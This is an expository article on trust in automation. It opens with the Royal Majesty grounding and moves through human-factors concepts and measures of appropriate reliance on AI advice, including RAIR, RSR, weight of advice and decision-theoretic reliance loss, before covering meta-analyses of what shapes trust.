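# Trust in automation: why people over-rely on machines and their designers

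## What do trust, reliance and over-reliance on automation mean?

Automation is technology that selects or interprets data, makes decisions, or controls a process, often in place of a person. Trust in automation is a subject within human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems. Researchers study why people rely on automated systems that are failing, and why they sometimes refuse help from systems that work well. Much of their vocabulary comes from aviation, shipping and industrial control, and a 1995 shipping accident illustrates most of it.

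### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot steered by positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes into the voyage the receiver's antenna cable worked loose and the receiver lost the satellite signal. It switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and compass heading, without correcting for wind or current. The receiver gave one second of chirps and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. Nobody noticed. Wind and sea pushed the ship to the west-southwest while the electronic map showed it on course. At 22:25 the next evening the ship ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came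 to about $7 million.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes how much evidence the crew had that the ship was off course. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, and investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer picked up a buoy on radar and assumed it marked the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but it probably marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. On the next watch, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights to the second officer. He never saw the next buoy in the lanes, yet about an hour after those reports he told the captain that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Shortly before the grounding, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second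 officer acknowledged each of the lookouts' reports but did not act on them.

The officers checked the ship's position, but their checks were not independent of the GPS receiver. Every hour they plotted the position by hand on a paper chart, using coordinates from that receiver. They also seem to have counted on an autopilot alarm that sounded when the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was itself dead reckoning from the same compass and speed log, the two positions agreed and the alarm stayed silent. The error went unnoticed for more than 34 hours by the NTSB's count (some later accounts give 24).

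The NTSB listed the officers' "overreliance" on the automated bridge first in its statement of probable cause. It also blamed the second officer's inaction, the design of the bridge system and the cruise line's training. The autopilot's manufacturer offered classroom and simulator courses, but according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the line, the owner had bought none.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

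The NTSB's finding of overreliance describes what the officers did, not what they expected of the equipment. Lee and See's review of the research, *Trust in automation* (2004), defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or another person will help someone reach a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Both conditions held on the Royal Majesty, because the officers could not observe the satellite link directly and a wrong position could put the ship aground.

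Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's information or actions, or leaving a task to it. Older work on trust between people blurred the distinction between trust and behaviour, variously defining trust as an expectation, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or the state of being at risk. Lee and See separate the two using a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. Trust is an attitude in this sequence. An operator can trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but still work by hand because there is no time to switch it on. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance, so an observer cannot infer trust from behaviour alone.

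Trust and reliance are closely connected. In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray ran two experiments with a simulated industrial process. Operators used the automation they trusted and took manual control when they distrusted it. The more they trusted the automation, the less they monitored it.

Whether trust in a system is a problem depends on its calibration, meaning how well it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Over-reliance and under-reliance describe behaviour. Over-reliance is relying on a system more than its performance in the case at hand warrants, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring a system that would have improved the result.

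Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is the degree to which trust varies with capability. A person who trusts an excellent system and a mediocre one about equally has poor resolution. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. The officers of the Royal Majesty showed poor specificity. Their GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and it was reasonable to trust it highly while it had a satellite signal. They trusted it just as much after it lost the signal.

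### What trust rests on

Lee and See distinguish three grounds of trust, which Lee and Moray had identified in 1992.

- **Performance** is what the system does, including how reliable and predictable it has been.
- **Process** is how the system works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
- **Purpose** is what the designers meant the system for, and whether people are using it for that.

Performance, process and purpose correspond roughly to the ability, integrity and benevolence that people look for in one another. The parallel is weakest for purpose, because a machine has no goodwill. Lee and See argue that operators can base this part of their trust on the designer's intent, if someone has told them what it was.

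The officers of the Royal Majesty had good grounds for trust in the system's performance, because it had given accurate positions for years, but not in its process or purpose. As for process, they probably did not know that the autopilot's alarm could not detect this fault. As for purpose, each device behaved as its maker intended, but the makers had not designed for the combination. Raytheon had designed the GPS receiver as a stand-alone device that would fall back on dead reckoning and then mark its data as invalid. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, did not expect a device that identified itself as GPS to send anything except satellite positions, and did not program the autopilot to read the invalid mark.

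People also infer one ground for trust from another, judging a system's method by its record or predicting its performance from its purpose. Operators often have only these inferences to go on, but they can be wrong. According to the research Lee and See review, trust tends to be more fragile when it rests on a single ground than when it rests on several.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

An older scheme, from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997), sorts what people do with automation into four categories. *Use* means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. The term does not imply bad intent here, though it does in much current discussion of AI. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse. Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers and so lost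 their benefits.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous event is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds wrongly in one per cent of normal hours. Over a thousand hours the crew will hear about eleven alarms, of which one is real. They then learn that most alarms are false, even though the alarm's specification is impressive.

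*Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it, leaving them with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. The concept of abuse is the most useful part of the scheme because it leads investigators to look beyond the operator. The officers of the Royal Majesty over-relied on the navigation system, and other people had made that easy. The GPS receiver had a connection for a loud external alarm, but the installer had not wired one up.

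### Complacency, automation bias and two kinds of error

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant. For example, the Royal Majesty's second officer testified that it was not his practice to use Loran-C to verify the GPS. Automation bias means following an automated cue, or relying on the absence of one, instead of using other available evidence. The same officer showed this bias when he trusted the map display over the lookouts' reports of lights and discoloured water. The two overlap, but automation bias can persist even after someone has received contrary evidence, while complacency is a failure to look for it.

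An omission error occurs when someone misses a problem because the system did not report it. The NTSB mentions a Northwest Airlines jet that crashed in Michigan in 1987 while trying to take off in the wrong configuration. The crew had apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking the wing flaps and slats themselves. Wiener and Curry had warned in 1980 that people come to treat a backup alarm as their main source of information, a pattern they called primary/backup inversion.

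A commission error is acting on a wrong automated recommendation. In *Human Factors in Automation Design*, Lee and Seppelt describe flight-planning software that calculates routes as if the weather forecast were certain. A pilot who accepts its route when the actual weather differs from the forecast makes a commission error. Lee and Seppelt report that people tend to make more errors of both omission and commission when they work with automation, and compare this to how people put in less effort when they work in a group.

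### The stages of automation

How much room there is for such errors depends on which parts of a task the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide automation into four classes of function, each of which can range from fully manual to fully automatic. Lee and Seppelt describe them as stages that mirror a person's own handling of information:

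| Stage | What the system does | On the Royal Majesty |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Senses, filters, highlights or warns | GPS receiver supplies positions |
| Analysing it | Interprets the situation | Bridge system plots the ship on a map |
| Choosing | Recommends or selects an action | Autopilot works out the steering correction |
| Acting | Carries the action out | Autopilot steers |

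A decision aid recommends or warns but leaves the final decision to a person. It can still influence that decision by changing what the person sees. If it highlights certain items, the person can still consider the rest, which is no longer possible if it filters the rest out.

As designers automate more of the stages, the operator turns from a controller into a monitor. The NTSB described the modern watch officer as "out of the control loop". A person watching an autopilot does not see the effect of every correction, as they would when steering by hand. When paper mills moved operators from the plant floor into control rooms, the operators lost the vibrations, sounds and smells by which many of them had judged the process. Lee and Seppelt also cite Bainbridge's observation that designers automate what they find easy to automate and leave people with the hardest tasks and less practice at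 them. Training does not always keep up with these changes. On the US Coast Guard's examination for radar operators, 75% of the items tested skills that new equipment had already automated.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports a trade-off in an experiment where thirty people shared a simulated control task with a computer in various ways. Automating the acting stage helped them most, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had been removed from that stage recovered less well.

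Results from simulations may not fully carry over to a real plant or ship's bridge. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models built on stages and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The stages are still a convenient way to describe what a machine does, but they are less useful for predicting what its operator will do.

### Two meanings of compliance

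Research on alarms uses "compliance" and "reliance" in a narrower sense. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) separates them as two responses to a warning system. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) defines compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from action as long as no alert sounds. People have reason to stop responding to an alarm that often sounds for nothing, and to keep checking for themselves if it stays silent through real faults. The Royal Majesty's officers had a problem of reliance in this sense, because they were waiting for an alarm that never came.

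From here on, compliance has its legal and administrative meaning of conformity with rules, as when a payment complies with sanctions law. Reliance has the broad meaning of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it.

### From control rooms to AI advice

Sheridan suggested in 1975 that trust might govern people's relations with automation as it does their relations with each other. Muir took up the idea in the 1980s, writing on trust in machines and the design of decision aids, and later tested it with Moray in the process-control experiments. Zuboff's field studies of computerised workplaces, published in 1988, found a similar role for trust outside the laboratory. Parasuraman and Riley's categories and the model of stages followed between 1997 and 2000, and Lee and See drew the work together in 2004. By 2025 researchers were studying students' trust in ChatGPT and clinicians' trust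 in medical AI. The machines in the early studies mostly controlled a physical process, so an operator could in principle check them by looking at a valve or a coastline, whereas a person who takes advice from a chatbot often has no independent way to check it.

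## When is relying on a machine a mistake, and how is that measured?

Whether accepting a machine's wrong output counts as over-reliance depends on what the person could have known at the time. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a task that a person gets right 60% of the time and an AI system gets right 99.999% of the time. Someone unsure of the answer should take the system's, and that choice is still sensible in the roughly one case in a hundred thousand when the system is wrong.

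### Why an accepted error does not prove over-reliance

Many experiments count reliance as appropriate when a person accepts correct advice or rejects wrong advice, and as over-reliance when the person accepts wrong advice. Fok and Weld object that nobody can apply this outcome-based standard until the outcome is known. The standard can also classify the same behaviour in opposite ways. Suppose two loan applications are identical, the system predicts that both borrowers will repay, and only one does. By this standard, a loan officer who followed the system both times was right in one case and wrong in the other. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by whether the person could expect the system to do better than they would themselves.

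Whether relying on a machine is a mistake depends on whether the person can recognise its errors. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish random errors, which follow no pattern that a person could notice, from systematic ones. If all the errors are random and the system is right more often than the person, the person does best by always following it. For example, if a system is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and a person would be right in 600, a person who overrides 100 outputs at random can expect to replace 95 correct answers with 60. Following every output gives better results, even though it means accepting all 50 errors.

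When a machine's errors are systematic, people can learn when to override it. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can fail in snow. Experienced photographers override it there, so they do better than the camera alone. A photographer who knew about snow and left the camera on automatic anyway would be over-relying on it.

### When a check pays

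Most real cases lie between these two. A person who checks an output will catch some errors, miss others, and now and then overturn an output that was correct. Checking pays on average if

**p·d·L > c + (1−p)·f·K**

where

- p is the system's error rate
- d is the chance that a check catches an error
- L is the loss avoided by catching it
- c is the cost of checking
- f is the chance that a check overturns a correct output
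- K is the loss from overturning it.

The left side is the average loss a check prevents, and the right side is the loss it causes, including damage to correct outputs.

In a hypothetical firm, a clerk checks the decisions of an automated payment screener. The screener is wrong in 5% of cases, and the clerk catches 60% of its errors. Each error caught saves $100, each correct decision overturned costs $100, and each check takes $1 of the clerk's time. A check then prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.6 × $100 = $3. If the clerk overturns 5% of the screener's correct decisions, a check costs an average of $1 + 0.95 × 0.05 × $100 = $5.75, and the firm would do better to accept the screener's decisions unchecked. If the clerk overturns only 1% of the correct decisions, the average cost falls to $1.95 and checking saves money. The firm breaks even when the clerk overturns a little over 2% of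 them.

A conscientious reviewer who catches most of the errors can still make the results worse by overturning correct outputs, which are far more common than wrong ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same point through signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise. If there are 19 correct decisions for every wrong one, and both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the clerk must be at least 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one to avoid making the results worse, even before counting the clerk's time. The ratio is 12 in the first case (0.6 against 0.05) and 60 in the second. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, describe over-reliance as setting too lenient a threshold for accepting AI output, given the stakes, and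 reflexive suspicion as setting too strict a one. They warn that a test which scores only the errors people catch will reward suspicion, since a clerk who overturned every decision would get full marks.

The result depends on the stakes and the quality of the system. If a missed error cost $200 instead of $100, checking would barely pay for even the less accurate clerk ($6 against $5.75). If the screener's error rate fell to 1%, a check would prevent an average loss of 60 cents, less than the clerk's time costs. Checking a better system less often is therefore not a mistake in itself.

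The condition assumes that someone knows p and that p stays the same. The GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty had an error rate close to zero for years, until a cable came loose. An organisation that stops checking altogether will not notice such a change, so it has reason to keep checking a sample even when the average check loses money. The condition also treats all payments alike. A clerk who can tell which payments the screener tends to get wrong should check those and pass the rest.

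### Asking people how much they trust a system

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it, most often with a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate its 12 items from 1 to 7. Seven of the items express trust ("I am confident in the system") and five express distrust ("The system is deceptive"). People who scored high on trust tended to score low on distrust, so the three researchers concluded that trust and distrust were opposite ends of one scale.

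In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested whether trust and distrust belong on a single scale. They had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rate them. A single scale fitted the answers poorly, and the fit became acceptable only when the researchers treated trust and distrust as two separate things. Many researchers, however, reverse the distrust items and average all 12. That average hardly separates someone who is both fairly trusting and fairly wary from someone with no opinion. If the first answers 5 to every item and the second answers 4, they score 4.2 and 4.0.

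*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to the questionnaire, although its analysis also found two factors. In each of the first two studies, 270 Americans read a short description of an AI application, such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant that helps choose a phone plan. Trust scores were much higher when the description showed a system that performed well or acted with integrity. In the first study, a statistical model that included trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in whether people intended to follow the system. McGrath and colleagues also produced a three-item version, since stopping to answer 12 questions interrupts the work that researchers want to observe. But the participants had only read about the systems, and they reported their trust and intentions in the same survey, so the 70% figure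 is evidence about what people say they would do.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's reported trust in an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425), so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. Those who trusted it less made more use of the underlying evidence. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". People can also follow advice they distrust. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who doubts the adviser but decides the advice is still the best option available.

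Trust is hard to measure partly because many questionnaires ask about a system's ability or integrity, which are reasons for trusting it, rather than about trust itself. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) reviews the methods in use, including physiological ones, against a model in which trust is one of six components. The review also finds that newcomers to the field tend to write their own untested questions, which makes their results hard to compare.

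### Counting agreement and changes of mind

Behaviour is easier to observe than trust but no easier to interpret. In the usual experiment a person answers alone, sees the system's advice, and then answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Suppose someone sorts 100 hotel reviews into genuine and fake in this way, with these results:

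| First answer | Advice | Reviews | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Right in all 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches to the advice in 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the first answer in 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Wrong in all 10 |

The person alone is right 70 times and the system 80 times. With advice, the person is right 79 times (60 + 12 + 7).

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the advice. In the example it is 85%, but in 70 of those 85 cases the person already agreed with the system, so the advice may not have influenced those answers. The switching rate, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the switch fraction, leaves those cases out by dividing the number of switches to the system's answer by the number of initial disagreements. The person switched in 15 of 30 disagreements, or 50%. Neither measure accounts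 for whether the advice was right, so a person who switched only to wrong advice could have the same score as one who switched only to correct advice.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)**

If someone first values a house at $200,000, sees a system's figure of $240,000 and settles on $220,000, the weight given to the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. Unlike a switching rate, this measure captures partial influence, but it is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. It also doesn't show which figure was closer to the truth.

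### Taking good advice and resisting bad advice

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that depend on whether the advice was right. Both include only cases where the person and the system disagree and one of them is correct.

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = correct advice that the person adopted after a wrong first answer ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = wrong advice that the person resisted after a correct first answer ÷ all cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice

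In the example, RAIR is 12/20, or 60%, and RSR is 7/10, or 70%. The usual outcome-based count would suggest more over-reliance, at 65%, because the person's final answer matched the system's in 13 of the 20 cases where the system was wrong. But in ten of those 13, the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice, so the advice misled them in only three.

The two ratios do not show whether the person should have relied on the system more or less. Someone who adopted every piece of advice would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, and would be right 80 times, once more than the person in the example. Good ratios also do not guarantee good decisions. Fok and Weld describe two people who can tell perfectly when an AI system is right, so both would score 100% on each ratio. The system is right only 10% of the time, and when it is wrong they depend on their own ability. One gets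 82% of the answers right and the other gets 55%.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the ratios on a real version of the hotel-review task, with 199 participants who each judged 16 reviews. Those who saw only the system's verdict had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%. Those who also saw highlighted words that had influenced the verdict had a RAIR of 38.9%, while their RSR of 69.5% was not significantly different. Although the highlights changed people's behaviour, they made no difference to reported trust, which averaged 4.45 without them and 4.40 with them. Across all participants, higher trust went with a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, meaning that people who trusted the system more took more of its correct advice and more of its incorrect advice.

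Schemmer and colleagues' interpretation of the low RAIR as severe under-reliance is doubtful. Their system was 86% accurate in general, but they chose the 16 reviews so that it would be right on exactly half. Participants working alone were right about 55% of the time, so they had little reason to defer to the advice on those reviews, although nobody had told them how accurate it was. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may also have lowered the RAIR, because people who have already committed to an answer may be slower to give it up.

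A single score for appropriate reliance, which counts correct advice accepted and wrong advice rejected, can hide over-reliance. If three-quarters of the advice is correct, a person who follows all of it without thinking scores 75%. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI system's advice raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants rejected 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

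### Measuring against an ideal decision-maker

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to a contradiction in the usual measures. When people do better with a system's advice than alone, but worse than the system alone, this suggests they should have followed the system more. Yet researchers who count errors in such experiments often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, and call it over-reliance.

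Guo and colleagues resolve this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. They define a person's level of reliance as

**γ = Pr(person follows the system | person and system disagree)**

A person over-relies on a system if they follow it more often than the ideal decision-maker would, and under-relies if they follow it less often. The loss from following the system too often or too seldom is measured separately from the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

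Suppose that 20 of the 30 disagreements in the hotel-review example concerned short reviews, where the system was right 18 times, and the other ten concerned long reviews, where it was right twice. An ideal decision-maker would follow the system on the short reviews and keep their first answer on the long ones, and so be right 26 times (18 + 8). The person in the example was right 19 times, seven fewer. The ideal decision-maker would follow the system in 20 of the 30 disagreements, or 67%, while the person followed it in 50% and so under-relied.

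Someone who followed the system only 15 times, but always on short reviews, could expect to be right 22 times. Guo and colleagues call the gap between 26 and 22 reliance loss, which comes from following the system too seldom, and the gap between 22 and 19 discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. They divide both losses by six, the number of correct answers the ideal decision-maker gains over always following the system. Telling people how accurate the system is might reduce reliance loss, but to reduce discrimination loss they would need some way to recognize the cases in which to follow it.

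This is the most defensible of the measures because it is based on what people could have known and gives little weight to mistakes with minor consequences. It is also the most demanding, because researchers need the person's unaided answer, the correct answer and a good account of what information was available. They can get all of this in an experiment, but a bank or a hospital seldom has it. The experiments also draw on a narrow group of people, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices rather than people who do such work for a living.

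### Complacency and the optimal rate of checking

Research on monitoring had run into a similar problem years earlier. Experimenters gave people several tasks at once, automated one of them, and counted the automation failures they missed. Many researchers took the misses as a sign of complacency. Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that misses alone do not show this. A person cannot watch several instruments at once, so the best schedule gives most attention to those that change quickly or matter most and little to one that hardly ever fails. Someone who follows that schedule perfectly will still miss some failures. To demonstrate complacency, researchers would have to show that the person checked less often than the optimal rate. Moray and Inagaki thought the word unfair as well as imprecise, and Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes them as writing that "To claim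 that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator".

In the payment example, a clerk who overturns 5% of the screener's correct decisions does best, at the stakes given, by not checking at all. That clerk will miss every error the screener makes but is not complacent. A clerk who overturns only 1% would be complacent to stop checking, because that costs the firm an average of $1.05 per payment.

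According to SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety, the optimal rate of checking is hard to define rigorously for people who supervise automated systems. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to define one for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. Its model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and the optimal strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When the model was applied to data from an earlier experiment, people with consistently reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and complacency should have made it less efficient. This result depends on the model. In the payment example, there is less reason to check as the system improves, so two reasonable models can give different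 answers about whether the same person checked enough.

Sometimes operators check a machine so rarely that there is little need to calculate the optimal rate of checking. The officers of the Royal Majesty went more than 34 hours without comparing the GPS position with Loran-C, although the comparison was easy and the ship was at stake. No plausible schedule would have left so long a gap. A charge of complacency is much harder to support when checking is slow, the other tasks are urgent and the potential loss is small.

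### Are complacency and trust folk models?

Dekker and Hollnagel's *Human factors and folk models* (2004) uses complacency as its main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that passes for a scientific explanation. The paper argues that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking it down into things researchers can measure, that they cannot be falsified, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. If an investigator says that a controller missed an alarm because of complacency, and the only evidence of complacency is the missed alarm, the explanation is circular. Defining complacency as "self-satisfaction" does not help because, in SKYbrary's account of the criticism, nobody has described a psychological mechanism that produces self-satisfaction and then a loss of vigilance.

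Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending the concepts of trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them). They pointed to a large body of experiments in which researchers had measured each one through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports. They argued that each is distinct from performance, so a researcher can measure it separately and test whether it predicts how well people do, a test the concept could fail.

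The reply defends the concept of trust convincingly. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by watching what people do, so the correlation of 0.425 between them, though modest, was not guaranteed. The case for complacency, which was not one of the three concepts the reply set out to defend, is weaker because researchers have often inferred it from the missed failures it is supposed to explain. Complacency becomes testable when researchers record how often people check the machine, for instance by tracking where they look or which screens they open, and compare that with a rate worked out beforehand. Few accident investigators have such records. Without them, an investigator can report that the crew did not check, but needs further evidence about the crew's workload, training and equipment to explain why.

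## What makes people trust a system, and how does trust change with use?

Two people can trust the same machine to very different degrees, and one person's trust can change within an hour of use. Hoff and Bashir's *Trust in automation* (2015), a review of 127 studies, divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which may vary with personality, culture and age. Situational trust depends on the circumstances of use, such as workload, risk and setting. Learned trust comes from what a person knows about the particular system, first by reputation and later from using it. On the Royal Majesty, an officer's general faith in electronics would be dispositional trust, the effect of a busy watch would be situational, and the confidence built up over three and a half years of accurate positions would be learned.

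All three layers describe an attitude, and most studies measure only stated trust, not reliance.

### Which factors matter most?

Researchers have tried to rank the factors that affect trust in several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. These use two measures of effect size. A correlation (r) runs from −1 to 1, and by convention about 0.1 is small, 0.25 medium and 0.4 large. A standardised difference (d, or g when corrected for small samples) is the gap between two groups' average trust, measured in standard deviations, and 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

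Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, concluded that the robot itself had the most influence on trust. Its performance, which includes reliability and false alarms, correlated with trust at 0.34, while attributes such as personality or human likeness correlated at only 0.03. The gap was narrower in experiments (d = 0.71 for performance and 0.47 for attributes), though only two of them had varied the robot's performance. Differences between people seemed to have almost no effect, but there was little evidence either way. Only two experiments had examined them, with effects of 0.01 and −0.88.

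Schaefer and colleagues (2016), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*, extended the analysis from robots to all automation. In their experimental data, characteristics of the person affected trust nearly as much as characteristics of the machine. Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2021), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, found that the person, the AI and the setting all had significant effects on trust, and that some of the factors were unrelated to how well the AI performed. *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), an update of the 2011 analysis, also found effects of the person, the robot and the setting. The 2011 finding about people was probably due to a shortage of studies.

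| Meta-analysis | Studies | System | Person | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues (robots) | 10 correlational, 11 experimental | r = 0.24, d = 0.67 | r = 0.09, d = −0.02 | r = 0.11, d = 0.47 |
| Schaefer and colleagues (automation) | 16 correlational, 30 experimental | r = 0.41, g = 0.53 | r = 0.16, g = 0.49 | Too few studies |
| Kaplan and colleagues (AI) | 65 articles | Significant | Significant | Significant |

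A newer and larger meta-analysis, in Yu's *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (2025), ranks the factors differently. Yu pooled 592 effects from 120 studies and corrected the correlations for measurement error. The strongest correlate of trust in AI was belief in the AI's ability (0.70), followed by a favourable attitude to technology in general (0.65) and social influence (0.57), meaning whether people who matter to the user think they should rely on AI. The quality of the AI's information had a weaker correlation (0.37), as did human likeness (0.32) and transparency (0.26). The AI's performance, which ranked first in the 2011 meta-analysis, correlated with trust at only 0.24.

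Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers gather the data. Someone who calls a system capable on one page of a questionnaire will probably call it trustworthy on the next, which inflates the figure for perceived ability. Yu found a similar pattern for performance, which had a correlation with trust of 0.36 in surveys and other correlational studies but 0.15 in experiments. The experimental figure is the better guide to how trust changes when a system improves. It is also well below the 2011 estimate for robots, a d of 0.71, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33.

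The AI's performance correlated at 0.28 with trust measured as an attitude and at 0.14 with trust measured as behaviour, although Yu could not rule out that this difference was due to chance. In the few studies that also measured results, people who trusted AI more performed worse (−0.38).

Hancock (2021), in a talk called *Trust in AI*, described the rigorous research on the subject as "threadbare" and added that a meta-analysis is only as useful as the studies in it. He also warned that designers could use a model of these factors to increase trust in malevolent systems. If human likeness or the opinion of friends raises trust, it does so whether the system is good or bad.

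### What people bring with them

Some people are more willing than others to trust a machine they have never used. In Yu's data, a general propensity to trust correlated with trust in AI at 0.25. The personality traits of agreeableness (0.10) and emotional stability (0.11) had weaker correlations, and gender and education made almost no difference.

People's disposition to trust probably matters most before they have any evidence of how a system performs. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI assistant and reported how accurate they expected it to be. Those with a higher propensity to trust automation initially expected higher accuracy, as did those who knew more about AI.

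The relationship between age and trust depends on whether researchers ask people about their trust or observe their behavior. Across all of Yu's studies, age had almost no correlation with trust (−0.01), but older people reported slightly less trust than younger ones (−0.06) and behaved as if they had slightly more (0.13). Older people also trusted AI more than younger people did when it had an identity of its own, such as a chatbot or avatar (0.15), and less when it was embedded invisibly in other software (−0.06). These effects are small, but a designer who only surveyed older users would expect them to rely on the system less than they do.

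Researchers know less about how culture affects trust, which Hancock and colleagues listed as a research gap in 2011. *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of 40 publications on chatbots, has since found that human likeness raised trust more in Eastern cultures, while perceived usefulness raised it more in Western ones. All the publications were in English, and comparing East with West overlooks a great deal of variation within each.

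### The task and the setting

On average, people trust a machine about as much when the stakes are high as when they are low. Yu found correlations close to zero between trust in AI and the task's risk (0.03), complexity (0.04) and uncertainty (0.00). But the results for risk varied widely between studies. The underlying correlations had a standard deviation of 0.20, so risk may well raise trust in some settings and lower it in others, perhaps because a dangerous decision can make people doubt either the machine or themselves.

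Some experiments have also been too small to settle much. Pearson and colleagues (2016), who designed a study of workload, perceived risk and dispositional trust, noted that an earlier study, with only 40 participants, had limited statistical power. Pak and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, pointed out that the leading models addressed only indirectly whether the field of use affects trust, so nobody could tell from them whether trust in a medical device should resemble trust in a car.

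A heavy workload can change how much people rely on a system without changing how much they trust it. Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004) studied how people using an automated tool detect deceptive data, and found that a heavy task load weakened the link between trust and use. People with too much to do used the automation to keep up, whether they trusted it or not.

### Reputation before use

People usually know something about a system before they use it. Hancock and colleagues describe SWORD, a military robot deployed in Iraq in 2007. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because technical faults had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to be safe. Other robots were never unpacked, often because they had a bad reputation. By contrast, a bomb-disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts.

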